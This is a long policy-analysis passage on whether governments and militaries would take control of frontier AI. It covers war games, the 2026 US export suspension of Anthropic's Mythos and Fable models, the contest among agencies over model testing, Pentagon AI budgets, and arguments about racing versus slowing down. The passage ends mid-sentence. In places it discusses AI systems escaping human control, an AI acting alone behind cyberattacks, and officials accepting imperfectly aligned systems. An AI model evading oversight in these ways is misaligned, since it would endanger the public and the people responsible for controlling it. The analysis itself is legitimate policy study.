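Some researchers have used role-playing to explore how governments might behave. In Intelligence Rising, a game about the future of AI, teams act as governments and AI companies. Each turn they choose policies and research projects, in public or in secret, and facilitators decide the outcomes, partly by rolling dice. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, reports what the facilitators saw in 43 games over four years. Races between the teams tended to destabilise the world. Players often reached international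 agreements but struggled to keep them robust. Corporate and national interests diverged, cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

RAND, an American research institute, has run crisis games in which participants play the president's senior national security advisers. In one scenario, *Robot Insurgency* (2025), they face a wave of AI-driven cyberattacks and do not know at first who is behind it. The responses players wanted depended largely on whom they blamed. A government can threaten or bargain with a hostile state, but neither approach is much use against an AI system that nobody controls.

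Watching how people play these games can help planners find problems they have missed. If many players ask for an option the real government lacks, such as a way to confirm quickly that an AI system acted alone, somebody should probably create it. Games can also reveal conflicts between goals that seem compatible.

These games are much less useful for testing whether governments would notice AI. Players of Intelligence Rising know that the game is about AI, and a RAND player starts in a meeting that someone has already called. A team of four also reaches a decision more easily than several departments with separate budgets. When the team orders a company to hand over a model, the facilitators decide the result in a minute or two, with no lawyers or inspectors involved and no change of secretary partway through. So the games mostly test how people make decisions, and they take much of the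 noticing and enforcement for granted.

Running more games would not solve this. If players nationalised a company in 30 out of 43 games, another 400 games would give a more precise estimate of how often players do it, but only for people who volunteer for AI exercises and face no consequences for losing. To learn about governments, researchers could run the same scenario with serving officials and with outsiders and compare the results, or write down predictions from the games and check them against a real crisis.

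### Washington reacts to Mythos

The United States faced something close to a real crisis in 2026. Anthropic had warned about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model and limited access to selected partners through a programme called Project Glasswing. Leicht reports that the administration stopped the company when it wanted to admit more partners, and that officials later told OpenAI to hold off on releasing its GPT-5.6 models. Leicht does not identify a law that required either company to obey.

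On 2 June the administration tried to turn this improvised arrangement into a procedure. Trump's executive order 14409 asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models 30 days before releasing them to any other organisation. Defense One (2026) reported that an earlier outline had asked for 90 days, and that the White House dropped that version after companies complained of overregulation. The final order forbids agencies to impose licensing or require developers to clear models in advance. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that the order doesn't compel companies to share any information about their latest models.

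This fits Leicht's description of overreach that is scaled back but then persists. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser, called the cut to 30 days "a game changer" because companies could do the review alongside their other release preparations. But the government gained a role in the release process that it had not had a year earlier. Leicht thinks this role matters more than the wording of the order. Once officials see each model before release, they can respond to a company a few days late and delay the release without banning it.

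The administration's most forceful action came ten days after the order and did not rely on it. Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos technology with added safeguards, on 9 June. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend exports of its Mythos and Fable models to all destinations and all foreign nationals, wherever they were. Anthropic took the models offline for everyone that day. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, explains that Lutnick feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would get hold of them. Officials also believed they knew a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had found only minor flaws, which other public models could find too.

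An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before. Others doubted that it had the power, because people use AI models remotely and export rules do not cover remote access. Anthropic complied anyway. The letter threatened criminal penalties, and a company preparing to go public has good reason not to challenge even a doubtful legal claim in court. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek article based on CNBC's reporting, says access returned after weeks of negotiation.

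Leicht says the administration overreacted because it did not feel included. That is hard to reconcile with a Reuters report in which a person close to Anthropic said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it before release. If this is true, the government approved the model and shut it down within about a week. Officials may have learned of a new way to defeat the safeguards, or the officials who feared the model may not have been the ones who approved it. The source had an interest in making the government look inconsistent, but whatever the government's reasons, the episode shows how quickly it could act against one of the strongest AI companies in the world.

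### The contest over access to models

The premise speaks of the state's competent parts seeking control. In Washington several parts sought it at once, often from one another.

The Commerce Department already had a testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that new agreements in May brought all five major American laboratories into CAISI's voluntary testing, and that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director then proposed a large testing centre under the Director of National Intelligence, which Commerce officials opposed. The Washington Post, as quoted by Zvi, cited one person who called the contest a "knife fight". White House officials had CAISI take down its announcement of the new agreements.

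The June order largely favored the security side. Under it, the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency design a test for dangerous hacking ability, and the NSA's director decides which models the framework covers. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that the test will be classified and that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress. Even some of the models' developers may not learn the threshold. The following week, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some in the administration were annoyed because they thought the order had created a new group to do work CAISI was already doing.

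Even then, the winners did not get everything they wanted. Three weeks after the order, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that some NSA staff could no longer use Anthropic's model. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that by late August the NSA had a key role in the new voluntary testing programme and wanted access to "all" AI models, but its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

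The Pentagon followed its own policy. In March it labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In May it announced agreements with eight other companies to put their AI on its classified networks, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) called a historic step. In September, Lutnick suggested that Anthropic and Trump were "in tune", and Michael responded that the supply chain label still applied, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026).

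This looks more like Allison's bargaining model than like one state with one plan. The quarrelling did not necessarily weaken the government's position towards the companies, because a company that faces three rival agencies has to worry about which will object next, and may become more cautious than it would under a single predictable regulator. Leicht thinks that after Fable 5 no sane developer would simply release a frontier model. But quarrelling does make it much harder for the government to pursue a strategy, because each agency can block a release without being able to commit the others to a plan.

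The companies also have commercial reasons to cooperate. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement whom Zvi quotes, doubts that a company with no interest in federal business would accept CAISI's terms, which include tests on models with reduced safeguards. She calls the result "a formally voluntary, procurement-driven evaluation regime". Zvi adds that the companies get useful information and goodwill from tests that barely slow them down. Both explanations suggest that cooperation could weaken if testing began to seriously delay releases.

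### An accord, a change of name and a task force

By September the government had plenty of reasons to ask Congress for permanent powers, but it chose to rely on promises. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Nextgov reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

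The accord is one page long. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, including for attempts to hack other systems. An internal team and then an independent auditor check that the monitoring works, and a board committee receives the reports. The companies can break these promises without violating federal law. The accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to write them into legislation.

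The executive order that Trump signed the same day, White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), has even less effect on the companies. It tells federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026) explains that the new term covers the same systems as the old legal definition for now, although the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new definition. A forecaster who searched government documents for the word "superintelligence" as a sign that officials were taking AGI seriously would have been misled that week by the many results from this change in terminology.

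On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Its vice chairs include Michael and the head of the Federal Trade Commission. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the task force will treat industry as the main vehicle for managing risks and will recommend improvements under powers the government already has. This suggests that Clayton's appointment is not a final victory for the intelligence agencies over Commerce.

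Clayton, one of the most senior people in American intelligence, gave a reason for the task force that is close to the premise. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Journal, since being second would leave the country more exposed to its adversaries. He concluded that the companies should keep building and the government should help them stay ahead. An official who sees AI's strategic value has a reason to control the companies, but also a reason to leave them alone so that they move faster.

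Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is an example of how the balance can shift. In June he was among those pushing for security officials to have more say over model testing. In early October, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*, he criticised AI leaders' warnings about existential risk as alarmist and said that the people at the laboratories had to accept responsibility. He may have seen no contradiction, since someone can worry about hackers attacking banks and still find talk of extinction unhelpful. But a forecast based on his alarm in June would have overestimated what he wanted the government to do in October.

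The Justice Department also set up its own task force in a memo of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's work as coordinating investigations, protecting American AI from misuse by foreign states and criminals, and advising on legislation that avoids "burdensome regulation". The task force gives federal prosecutors a common point of contact on AI, but no new power over how a company trains or releases a model.

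### How much control the government gained

Setting the events side by side shows how loosely attention, authority and control were connected:

| | What worried officials | Formal authority | Effect on the companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on Mythos access | Hacking | None that Leicht identifies | Anthropic did not expand access as it wished |
| June order | Hacking | The NSA designates models but cannot compel access | Companies may volunteer for early review |
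| Letter on Fable 5 | Use by foreign militaries | Export control law, on disputed grounds | Models offline for weeks |
| September accord | Loss of public trust and unsafe models | None | Companies promise to check themselves |
| Super Intelligence Force | Losing the lead to rivals | Existing powers only | A report, with any change still to come |

The strongest control came from the Fable 5 letter, though its legal authority was doubtful. The accord was far more public and attracted the presidents and chief executives of the largest companies, but it gave officials no new means of stopping a release. Measuring control by the number of orders and task forces would wrongly rank the accord above the letter.

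Officials dispute that they control releases. One told CNBC that all cooperation is voluntary and that companies still decide when and how widely to release their models. This is mostly accurate as a description of the law, but hard to accept as a description of what happened to Fable 5.

In these episodes, the government controlled only access to finished models. It gained no say in what the companies trained, how fast they worked or which research they pursued, which are the decisions Aschenbrenner's project would take over. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* (2026), relaying a report by India Narrative, argues that Washington will depend on the companies' assurances until it can assess advanced systems itself. This is a little too strong, because CAISI and the NSA do test models, but an agency that sees a model 30 days before release still has to rely on the company's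 account of most of what happened in the months before.

The evidence better supports the prediction that capable governments would notice advanced AI than the prediction that they would take control of it. American officials saw that AI mattered to national security, and several agencies competed hard for access to it. But they noticed after a company had shown them a working system, and mostly because of the danger of hacking. The evidence also comes from one country in one year, under a president who often changes course, so Beijing and London may behave differently.

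Aschenbrenner's forecast could still prove right because its dates have not passed, but by November 2026 the government had taken none of the larger steps it requires. Leicht's forecast looks better, although he was partly describing events that had already happened, and the accord does not fit well with his prediction that government control would tighten after every scare. The task force's report offers a fairer test. A recommendation that Congress let an agency block releases would support his view. So would a permanent office that took over the task force's work, as the task force's charter allows, and began to delay models without a new law. If the report appears, the task force dissolves and the companies still decide when to release their models, then the June interventions were closer to a panic than to the first stage of a takeover.

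## Would militaries put AI research first, and could they use the results?

The argument's third premise, that militaries will put AI research first, combines three claims: militaries want AI, they pay for frontier research, and they can use the results. A military may want AI badly and still leave the research to private companies. A defence ministry may also buy the best model on the market and keep fighting much as before, because nobody has changed troop training or approved the software for classified networks.

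### Wanting AI

American officials have wanted military AI for years. In 2018 Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Its *Final Report* (2021) warned that the country was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. It called for the armed forces to be "AI-ready" and the Pentagon to be spending at least $8 billion a year on AI research and development by 2025. Several commissioners held senior posts at companies that sell computing to the government, so the report is weaker evidence of what generals wanted.

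According to trevor, information warfare already gives militaries a reason to want AI. People in modern democracies dislike casualties, so a government at war has to keep winning over the public, especially educated elites. Social media companies hold records of how billions of people react to what they see. A machine-learning system can use these records to try variations on a message until one works on a particular type of person, and a military that ignored this method would leave its rivals with an advantage.

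The incentive is real, but trevor gives no example of a military that has built such a system. He also claims that manipulation techniques improve tenfold about every four years, without explaining how anyone measured this. The systems he describes depend more on behavioural data and access to social media platforms than on the next frontier model, so a military could pursue them without caring much about frontier research.

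Better evidence came in January 2026, when the Pentagon, renamed the Department of War by the Trump administration, issued three coordinated memoranda on AI and data, followed by a speech from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, summarises the package. In the strategy memo, the Department of War (2026) ordered every part of the military to become "AI-first". Each service chief had 30 days to name someone to lead AI integration, and exercises that made no meaningful use of AI would have their funding reviewed. New commercial models should reach the troops within 30 days of public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute.

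Hegseth also wrote that his commanders had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment. AI researchers use the word to mean getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend, but in an office memo it might mean agreement between departments. If he meant it as researchers do, he was telling the military to accept some AI systems that do not reliably do what it wants.

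A critic in Inkstick objected that the memo measures success by how fast systems are adopted, not how reliable they are. This is a little unfair, since Hegseth also asked for measures of each system's effect on missions and tied future funding to them. But he also tied funding to usage, which a commander can raise by telling people to log in.

### Paying for research

Budgets are a better guide to priorities than memos. In the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026), officials asked for $58.5 billion for AI and for linking the services' command systems. Four items make up nearly all of it:

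| Item | Request | What it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| AI Arsenal | $46.0 billion over several years | Government-owned computing infrastructure |
| Integration | $6.8 billion | Fitting existing AI into weapons, offices and workflows |
| Maven Smart System and Joint Fires Network | $2.3 billion | Software for command and targeting |
| AI research and development | $2.2 billion | New technical approaches |

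The $58.5 billion is about 4% of the department's total request of $1.45 trillion, and the research item is about 0.15%. The department plans to rely on the leading American companies for frontier models, and it already offers their products to staff through a platform called GenAI.mil.

Private spending is far larger. Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026. The whole AI Arsenal comes to about 6% of that, and the military's AI research to 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the companies' total includes ordinary cloud computing and Amazon's warehouses but leaves out what OpenAI and Anthropic pay their researchers. Still, no plausible correction would make the Pentagon the main funder of frontier AI. Hegseth does not seem to want that role for it, since he proposes in his memo to draw on the "hundreds of billions"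 that private investors are already putting in.

The AI Arsenal is the part of the request that could change this. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) describes the department's existing computing as disconnected clusters of chips, bought ad hoc, that are inefficient to run and too expensive to keep. The Arsenal would replace them with government-owned data centres, regional centres near military commands and portable containers of chips for use in the field. It would also support a "strategic training core", which might let the military train its own large models. *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) gives a smaller figure of $29.5 billion for supercomputing under the same initiative.

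Most of this money may never arrive. All $46 billion is "mandatory" funding that depends on a reconciliation bill, which can pass the Senate with a simple majority. The Pentagon requested money this way for several priorities, including AI, drones and missile defence (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Senate appropriators already doubted in June that such a bill would pass (Novelly, *‘A terrible risk’*, 2026). In August, Emil Michael privately told Republican senators that preserving the American lead would take significant spending on AI (Gökmen, *Pentagon seeks 4th budget reconciliation package on military funds*, 2026). By November, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee was saying that the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026).

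Senators kept part of the request by moving nearly $69 billion of it into the regular budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* opens with a list of the bill's significant investments. The list includes munitions, drones, missile defence and shipbuilding but not AI infrastructure, although some AI money may come under other headings. Without the Arsenal, the AI request is $12.5 billion, less than the $14 billion the Senate bill provides for the F-35 fighter.

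If the military put AI first, it would give up other things to pay for it. There are some signs of this in the Pentagon's proposal to reduce or end funding for an early-warning aircraft and two types of helicopter. Michael has also said that if Congress refused the extra money, the department would consider giving up some of its costlier conventional weapons to keep buying drones, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*. But buying drones is different from funding AI research, and officials told DefenseScoop (2026) that the roughly $70 billion for drones and drone defences would all go to existing systems and technologies.

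In *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, Lackey (2026) ranks two White House directives of June 2026 among the most ambitious on AI in American history. A forecaster who read only the directives would expect a far bigger military programme than Congress seems willing to fund.

Outsiders know much less about China. Chinese military planners write about "intelligentised" warfare, so they clearly want AI. In 2021, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology used procurement records to estimate that the Chinese military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, mostly with private suppliers. That estimate is old and leaves out secret contracts. It suggests that the Chinese military buys AI from companies, much as the American military does, and doesn't support the idea that generals direct frontier research.

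### The missing signs of a military push

Leicht made a similar argument from missing evidence in March 2025. Securitisation usually means treating an issue as a threat to the state's survival, which justifies exceptional measures. Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, uses the word more loosely, for any shift of decisions about AI from civilian and commercial circles to national security ones. He listed signs that should accompany such a shift and found hardly any of them in the United States. Most look different now:

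| Sign | March 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Major researchers join military projects | None visible | Still none visible |
| The military acquires AI chips on a huge scale | None visible | $46 billion requested but not approved |
| Broad contracts with AI companies | A few, such as one with Scale AI | Contracts of up to $200 million each with four leading developers in 2025, then agreements with eight companies for classified networks |
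| Commands reorganise around AI | No strong push | Ordered in the January memo, with a new command for autonomous warfare planned |

Leicht also noted that President Trump barely mentioned military uses when he presented Stargate, a $500 billion private plan to build data centres for OpenAI. Leicht thought the Chinese Communist Party's involvement with AI companies was more like its involvement with carmakers than its close control of military contractors.

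Leicht's explanation for the missing signs still mostly holds. AI companies already have commercial reasons to improve their models, investors fund the work, and competition keeps them from becoming complacent. A government takeover would be expensive and might scare off investors. The Manhattan Project was different because nobody would have built an atomic bomb for profit. Leicht also thought general AI models had little military value compared with their economic value, because military use requires more reliability than office work. That now looks too dismissive, at least for hacking, given how Washington reacted to Mythos.

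He conceded that the public evidence was compatible with a large secret effort. Some military AI work is certainly secret. The 2027 request includes $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", and the details are classified. That is about a twentieth of the AI Arsenal, and a rival to the frontier companies would need far more money.

The absence of leading researchers is the most telling sign, because the Pentagon can't hire them as easily as it can buy chips. An example that trevor takes from the historian Audra Wolfe suggests that public opposition can drive scientists away from military work. During the Cold War, a secret group of physicists called the Jasons advised the Pentagon on subjects such as missile defence. After the New York Times published summaries of some of their reports in 1971, protesters besieged a laboratory at Columbia University and several Jasons resigned. AI researchers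 today also have much better-paid alternatives than physicists had then.

Leicht warned mainly that predictions of securitisation could bring it about. Defence contractors gain from the prediction, the top AI developers might use government ties to keep out competitors, and safety advocates may hope that Republicans will accept regulation in the name of national security. Forecasters should therefore give less weight to what these groups say about the Pentagon's plans, and look at signed contracts and approved budgets instead.

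### What makes armed forces change

Scholars have long disagreed about how an army or navy comes to fight in a new way. Barry Posen argued in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) that armed forces rarely change on their own, because they are large organisations that prefer predictable routines. He thought civilian leaders who fear a rival have to intervene, usually with help from military mavericks who know the technical details. In the late 1930s, for instance, British ministers pushed a reluctant Royal Air Force to spend more on fighters and less on bombers, and the RAF won the Battle of Britain with those fighters in 1940.

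Stephen Peter Rosen disagreed in *Winning the Next War* (1991). He thought that mavericks had too little standing to change much, and that the Royal Air Force had worked on air defence well before ministers intervened. He argued that a peacetime military changes when respected senior officers create a promotion path for younger ones who practise the new way of fighting. Admiral William Moffett did this for American naval aviation in the 1920s. From 1926 the law reserved command of aircraft carriers for aviators, so an ambitious officer could learn to fly without ruining his career.

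The January memo fits Posen's account, since a civilian who fears losing a race is ordering the services to change and a board is ready to remove obstacles. Air University reported that Hegseth said barriers in testing, contracting and data sharing now counted as operational risks and that "we are blowing up these barriers".

Rosen's theory implies slower change. The Army is adding specialties in drones and robotics and has renamed one of its commands the Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, according to Primary Ignition's *Pentagon Drone Production Funding Push Reaches $50B in New Reconciliation* (2026). Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026) reported that the acting Army secretary pointed to a robotics specialty that lets warrant officers keep their skills and teach other soldiers. But warrant officers are technical specialists, and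 their track doesn't normally lead to general. A young captain who wants to command a division still has better reasons to choose infantry or armour. This would change if the planned autonomous warfare command offered senior posts to people who had spent their careers on drones, but even then they would take most of a generation to reach the top ranks.

### Adoption capacity

Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that some militaries adopt an innovation while others with the same information do not because they differ in adoption capacity, the ability to pay for a new technology and reorganise to use it. He measured the cost as financial intensity, which rises with the unit price and falls when civilian buyers share the cost of development. He called the ability to absorb disruptive change organisational capital. A military has more of it if it spends money on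 experiments and defines its task broadly, and less if it is old, because old organisations accumulate people who can block change.

Very few navies have mastered aircraft carriers, because carriers require a lot of money and reorganisation. Suicide bombing costs almost nothing, but some long-established armed groups never adopted it because it didn't fit how they were organised.

To apply this to frontier AI, a forecaster first has to decide what the military is adopting, because the answer is different for different uses. These ratings are rough judgements and are not Horowitz's own:

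| Use | Financial intensity | Organisational capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | Very high | High |
| Office assistants built on commercial models | Low | Low |
| AI support for planning and targeting | Moderate | High |
| Swarms of cheap drones | Low per drone | Very high |

Only a handful of governments could afford to train a frontier model, but a military that rents one shares the development cost with millions of civilian customers. Small drones are also cheap, and the Army expects to get about 340,000 of them for $1 billion, or roughly $3,000 each. The 2027 mandatory request includes 53 F-35s for about $6.7 billion, so the price of one F-35 would buy more than 40,000 of the drones. The drones can't do an F-35's job, but the price difference explains why money alone won't decide who uses drones well.

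Organisational capital is harder to judge. The Pentagon now spends heavily on experiments, and the memo's Swarm Forge project pairs elite units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting. It does badly on the other two measures. The services are very old, and they often define their tasks by the machines they operate, such as fighters and tanks, which makes it difficult for them to see a cheap replacement as progress.

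Horowitz expects established powers to lose some of their advantage to newer, more flexible forces when an innovation is cheap but requires a lot of reorganisation. The United States should therefore do best at the uses where money matters most, such as large computing centres, and find drone swarms harder than you would expect from its budget.

*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* gives a reason to expect even a flexible military to have trouble using AI. Commercial AI succeeds because companies have plentiful data, many chances to practise and courts to enforce their contracts. Wars are rare, confusing and lawless, and the enemy tries to spoil the data. The computer scientist David Parnas raised an early version of this problem in the 1980s, when he resigned from an advisory panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. He argued that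 nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before the war it was built for, and that programmers would have no time to repair it during a battle lasting 30 to 90 minutes.

This objection applies much less to AI that writes reports or schedules repairs, where conditions resemble those of an ordinary business. The Pentagon seems to have reached the same conclusion, since its extra $500 million for the January memo's showcase projects would go to cyber operations, intelligence reporting, manufacturing and maintenance. The objection is also weaker in a long war with cheap weapons, because a drone doesn't have to work the first time and can get new software within days if it fails.

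### Replicator, the F-35 and Palantir

The Replicator programme tested much of Horowitz's theory. In August 2023 the Pentagon promised to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, mainly to deter China. By the deadline it had fielded hundreds. Puresource News, an anonymous and therefore weak source, reports that the programme had no budget line of its own, so officials had to take money from elsewhere, and that it failed to buy software that could command large swarms of different drones. If this is right, the Pentagon could obtain the drones but could not get them to work together, as Horowitz's theory would predict.

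The government responded with far more money. The Pentagon planned nearly $55 billion for Replicator's replacement, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (Breaking Defense, 2026), up from about $225 million the previous year (Fox News, *Pentagon Request Jumps From $225M To $55B For Drones*). In October, Hegseth asked for roughly $50 billion in reconciliation money for autonomous systems. This may largely be the same money as the $53.6 billion for drones in the budget request, which also depends on reconciliation, although news reports treated the two as separate.

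Of the $53.6 billion, $4.3 billion is for training people and building the institutions to use drones, and $4.5 billion is for the software that lets drones operate together. The software spending addresses Replicator's reported weakness. Hegseth expects the military to be dealing with "hundreds of thousands" of attack drones within the year. If units receive and train with them by then, the Pentagon will have adapted faster than Horowitz's theory predicts.

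Auditors' findings give less reason for optimism about anything that goes through normal procurement. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2025 that the Pentagon's major weapon programmes were expected to take almost 12 years on average to deliver even an initial capability. A weapon delivered on that schedule in 2026 would have been started in 2014, before any large language model existed. In 2023 GAO found that the department had not fully defined its AI workforce, so it couldn't reliably say how many AI specialists it had or needed. The Pentagon also failed its ninth financial audit in 2026, although that reflects its bookkeeping more than its ability to fight.

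The F-35 is the best-known example of slow procurement, and its problems are increasingly in its software and computing hardware. GAO reported in 2025 that Lockheed Martin had delivered every aircraft late in 2024, by an average of 238 days. A package of upgrades called Block 4 was at least five years behind schedule and would deliver fewer improvements than planned. The Pentagon can still produce advanced weapons, since the F-35 is a formidable aircraft that around twenty countries fly or have ordered. But the delays make Hegseth's rule about installing new AI models within 30 days look very hard to follow on any aircraft.

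Palantir's lawsuit is about a different obstacle. The Army wanted to build its own system for analysing intelligence. Palantir already sold one and sued in June 2016, claiming the Army had unlawfully refused to consider it. A judge ruled that October that the Army had broken a law requiring it to check whether commercial products could meet its needs, and an appeals court agreed in 2018. In 2019 the Army chose Palantir for a contract worth more than $800 million. Palantir now also makes Maven, one of the systems in the 2027 AI request.

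Sceptics cite the Palantir case as evidence of military incompetence, and they have a point about 2016. The office responsible for the Army's own system had little reason to welcome a competitor, as Allison's organisational routine model would predict. But the Army reversed its position within three years, under pressure from a court and from Palantir. The companies that build frontier models start in a much better position than Palantir did, because Hegseth has ordered the military to use their products. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that he expects them to accept his terms in return.

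### How much of the premise holds

Militaries do want AI, and the evidence for this has become much stronger since 2025. In the United States, the evidence comes from the Pentagon's top leaders and includes their stated willingness to accept flawed systems for the sake of speed.

Private companies, not militaries, currently do and pay for frontier research. The Pentagon is requesting 20 times as much money for computing infrastructure as for AI research. This conclusion would be weaker if the AI Arsenal were approved, especially if the military used the training core to build models that rivalled commercial ones.

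Whether militaries can absorb the results depends on the use. The Pentagon can probably give soldiers access to a commercial model within months, faster than many civilian agencies manage. Large drone forces and AI-assisted command will take longer because they require new careers, training and habits. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticised the "slow and incomplete application of lessons from modern battlefields" and said one-time funding would not be enough to fix the military's problems. Participants in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* criticised the national strategy for assuming that a lead in technology automatically brings military advantage.

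The premise would be more accurate if it said that militaries will try hard to buy the best AI, depend on private companies to invent it, and use much of it badly for years. This still gives generals a strong interest in what those companies do. But a military that buys its AI has less control over the pace of research than one that runs the laboratories, and it has less to lose if the research slows down.

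## Would a capable state resist a slowdown?

The argument's fourth premise is that governments and militaries will resist attempts to slow AI down. Even a military that buys its AI from companies could oppose a slowdown, because a general may care more about a rival's research going faster than about the pace of research at home.

### The case for resistance

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes one of the best-known arguments that a capable state would resist a slowdown. It starts from a common view of international relations, in which no authority stands above states, so each has to protect itself and watches its power relative to others. It argues that governments see AI as a means to military dominance, and that voluntary pauses by the industry "cannot change this reality".

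They are especially doubtful about plans for the major powers to agree to stop once tests find a dangerous ability such as hacking. Militaries want that ability, so the test result meant to trigger the pause would make the AI more attractive to them. A treaty would not help without a way to verify it, since each side would fear that the other was still working in secret and would carry on itself.

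They also think officials in an AI race might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of the technology, reasoning like those who said "Better dead than Red" during the Cold War. By contrast, when Manhattan Project scientists worried that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million.

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, made a similar argument against a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. It argued that the United States would "hand an enormous advantage to China" if it stopped alone. As evidence, it cited a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, announced by the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba.

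This is a good argument against a state stopping alone or relying on rivals' promises to stop, but a much weaker one against states stopping together if they can check that the others have stopped. Hendrycks and colleagues write that if people let AI systems take over AI research at full speed, losing control is "highly likely and the default". A government that believed this would badly want nobody to do it. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect rival states to hold each other back by threatening sabotage, rather than race freely.

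### Seeing the danger as well as the prize

The main objection to the premise is that a state able to see AI's military value can also see its dangers. Katzke and Futerman (2025) develop this objection in *The Manhattan Trap* by accepting the assumptions of people who want the United States to race. They grant that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that if all this were true, a race would be extremely dangerous.

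A well-informed China would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centres before the project finished. The United States could avoid an attack if China had not recognised what superintelligence meant, but then there would be no Chinese project to race against. It could also try to keep its project secret, but enormous data centres are hard to hide. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, which implies a race too close for either side to have time for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to escalate into war.

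An AI that could overwhelm the world's militaries would also be extremely dangerous to lose control of. Even if its makers kept control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over China, which would threaten the democracy the AI was meant to defend.

Katzke and Futerman admit that a state can understand all this and race anyway. In their example, American officials think that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control, and that if they hold back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it. They consider Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control, so they take the smaller risk and go ahead. The decision is rational from their point of view, even though it risks everyone's lives to avoid an outcome that most of humanity would survive.

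They propose reducing the 20%. If American officials were confident that China would hold back, they would have no reason to take the 10% risk. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which both states prefer mutual restraint but each will race if it expects the other to.

The objection mistakenly treats the state as a single observer. Governments have large, old and well-funded offices for assessing rivals' weapons, but very few people whose job is to judge whether an AI system would escape control, and experts disagree on that question. Security officials may also be slow to accept a danger that would restrict them. According to one forum writer, the American national security establishment consistently supported the view that nuclear winter was implausible. That view was convenient for people who planned nuclear wars, but the science was uncertain, so their support for it doesn't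 prove bad faith.

The same writer describes three routes to a slowdown, which depend on different kinds of awareness:

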